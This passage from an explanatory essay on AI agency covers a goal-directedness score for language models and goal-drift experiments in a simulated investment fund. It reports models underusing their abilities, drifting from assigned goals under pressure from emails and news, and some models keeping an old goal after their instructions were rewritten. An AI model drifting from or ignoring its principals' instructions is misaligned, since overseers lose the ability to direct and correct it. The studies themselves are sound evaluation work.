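- **Adaptation.** A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

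Abel and colleagues call this set of choices a reference frame. They present their argument as philosophical and leave a formal proof for later. They do not settle how to choose a frame, though they suggest we might prefer frames that help us predict or explain.

If agency is relative to a frame of reference, the liberality objection is incomplete until it specifies one. "The criteria count the thermostat as an agent" and "the thermostat is not an agent" could both be true in different frames, in which case the critic and the defender would only seem to disagree. Similarly, a passenger can be at rest relative to a train and moving relative to the track.

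Frame-dependence is a poor defence of the three conditions if every frame is as good as every other. Even the rock would then be an agent in some frame, which concedes more than the critic asked for. Telling a court that a company is an agent in one frame would also be useless, since its lawyers could choose another. If some frames are better than others, the critic can restate the objection using the best one, so the dispute shifts to which frame to use.

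A realist can also deny that the choices are as arbitrary as Abel and colleagues suggest. Someone who moves the boundary to include the stick is asking about a different system, and each question may have a definite answer. Abel and colleagues recognise that the boundary may be a special case for this reason. An experimenter who leaves out the cheese won't discover that the mouse wants it, but the mouse still does. Two people who disagree about whether a fixed rule is "adaptive" may disagree only about the word, while agreeing about everything the system would do.

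The need to choose a principle for goals is harder to dismiss. List's second condition gives a reason to reject the rock's supposed goal, because nothing in the rock prompts it to act when an observer is unconvinced. The condition is less clear about the spoon robot or a thermostat with several heaters, so a defender has to choose a threshold for those cases.

### Do language models use the abilities they have?

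A system may fail at a task because it lacks the necessary ability or because it does not use the ability it has. The difference matters if agency comes in degrees, since a scale based on success alone would rank a good tidying machine above an infant. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, propose a measure that corrects for ability:

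GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

Here R is the system's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is the result it would get by making full use of its abilities. Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and choosing at random gives 15 centimetres on average. A system that can measure blocks well enough to reach 17 but averages only 16 scores (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. An infant who made full use of its abilities would score 1, even if its tower were shorter.

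Everitt and colleagues estimated R* by testing each skill separately and simulating what a model with those skills could achieve. The blocks existed only in a text-based simulation, and each measurement of a block contained a random error, so a model could improve its estimate by measuring again. In March and April 2025 they tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks.

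Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built two uneven towers without taking any. The greater length of the larger tasks did not explain the difference. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they remained well below what it could do.

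In one task, the simulation had a 20 per cent chance of replacing the model's action with a random one, and a 20 per cent chance of adding an irrelevant Wikipedia passage to its reply. No model did the task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored very highly for goal-directedness despite these disturbances. This is some evidence of what Pettit calls situational robustness, at least in a small world with no more than five blocks.

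The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about them. But the score measures only how far a model pursues the goal in its prompt. Its developers may also have trained it to keep its answers short, and a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing brevity effectively. People also weigh their goals against the effort they require.

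The score also cannot separate agents from other things. A thermostat that always switches correctly does everything it is capable of, so it would score 1, higher than most of the language models. The score is useful for comparing systems that we already have some reason to treat as agents.

### Goal drift

We would expect a system with a goal to keep to it for some time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this by putting language models in charge of an imaginary investment fund. They instructed each model either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Emails and news stories then pushed it towards the other goal, but never ordered it to switch. If a model put 80 per cent of its budget into suitable stocks without this pressure and 60 per cent with it, its drift score was 0.2.

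The experiment covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 runs per condition. When the instructions simply stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to maximise profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for models told to minimise emissions. Drift fell sharply when the instructions added that this was the model's only goal and that it should ignore the other one.

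In a harder version, the model had to pursue profit for a while so that it could reduce emissions later, and then switch back. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this almost perfectly even after 64 rounds of seeking profit, whereas GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16. The models were generally worse at selling the stocks they no longer needed than at choosing new ones.

Arike and colleagues suspected that the models were copying patterns in their own earlier behaviour. When they replaced the profit-seeking rounds with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so length alone was not the main cause. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the model's replies with nonsense, drift rose with the number of nonsense replies. They call this evidence only suggestive because most correlations were not statistically significant.

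The easier version of the test may be weak, because a model can keep buying the right stocks under pressure by repeating what it did in earlier rounds, much as a robot can clear a kitchen floor by following a fixed route. In the harder version, repeating earlier behavior no longer achieves the goal, just as the fixed route would fail if the robot were moved to another room.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, using ten runs per condition. Apart from minor fluctuations, all the models kept to the goal of maximising profits for 30 rounds under pressure. The researchers then had them take over from a GPT-4o mini that had already drifted. In a separate experiment, each model pursued profit for 15 rounds, and then the researchers rewrote its original instructions to tell it to minimise emissions.

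| Model | After taking over from a drifting model | After the change to its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Returned to the assigned goal | Adopted the new goal |
| GPT-5-mini | Returned to the assigned goal | Adopted the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Continued the drift | Adopted the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning version | Usually recognised the goal but pursued it poorly | Adopted the new goal |
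| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Usually drifted to some extent | Kept to the old goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning version | Usually recognised the goal but pursued it poorly | Usually adopted the new goal |
| Qwen3-235B | Continued the drift | Kept to the old goal |

The takeover resembles a new manager replacing one who neglected the company's stated purpose. Some models went back to the instructions and others carried on as before. If the agent is the whole running program, including its record of past decisions, the takeover tests whether the program's goal survives the replacement of one of its parts, as Pettit's internal robustness requires. Only the two GPT-5 models passed consistently, and only GPT-5.1 did so in the longest version of the harder test, which included 32 rounds of pursuing a temporary goal.

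Some of the apparent drift probably came from misunderstanding. GPT-5-mini struggled after the takeover until the instructions made clear that its budget included the stocks it already held. A model's tendency to obey the original instructions over a later user message did not explain the results, since Qwen3-235B was among the better models at this but still drifted after the takeover.

Menon and colleagues also ran a smaller set of trials, which they treat as preliminary, in a simulated emergency department. They instructed the model to prioritize insured patients, while staff messages and patients' deaths pushed it to treat the sickest first. A model that switched to treating the sickest first would get a high drift score, but it might pursue that new goal very steadily. Drifting from an assigned goal is therefore different from having no goal. Someone may become a lawyer to help the poor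 and end up mainly trying to make money, but we don't conclude that they were never an agent.

These experiments are most useful for deciding how robust a particular program is. They show, for instance, that a model that stays steady in its own runs may not stay steady when it inherits a run from another model. They don't establish how robust language-model agents are in general, because they involve only a few artificial settings and developers have since released stronger models. A realist also can't use them to determine whether a model's steady behaviour comes from a state that represents its goal. Arike and colleagues say that they take Dennett's stance and make no claims about what goes on inside the models.

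### Looking for goals inside the model

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines the two kinds of evidence. A language model has to find its way to a target on a grid with obstacles. The researchers compare its moves with the best possible ones. They also train probes, simple programs that try to read the model's representation of the grid and its plan for the next several moves from its internal activity. They can then check whether a move made sense given what the model represented. If the model moves into a dead end because it represented a wall in the wrong place, the fault may lie in its representation of the grid and not in its pursuit of the target.

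A model may not use everything we can read from its activity. An internal pattern that has no effect on what the model does is like a notes file that Ana's program never reads. To find out whether a pattern has an effect, we have to change it and see whether the model's behavior changes.

Boddy and Joseph propose a method of this kind but have not yet tested it. Their "agency sliders" would use probes to measure a model on each of their three dimensions of agency, then directly alter the model's internal activity to raise or lower those measurements.

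Altering the goal itself would be a more informative test of List's conditions. Researchers could look for an internal pattern that differs between a model told to maximise the fund's profits and one told to minimise its emissions, then replace one pattern with the other. This would be like turning a thermostat's dial while the room's temperature stays the same. If the model started buying different stocks while its estimates of prices and emissions stayed the same, that would be good evidence that it has separate states for its goal and its information, and that it acts on the two together.
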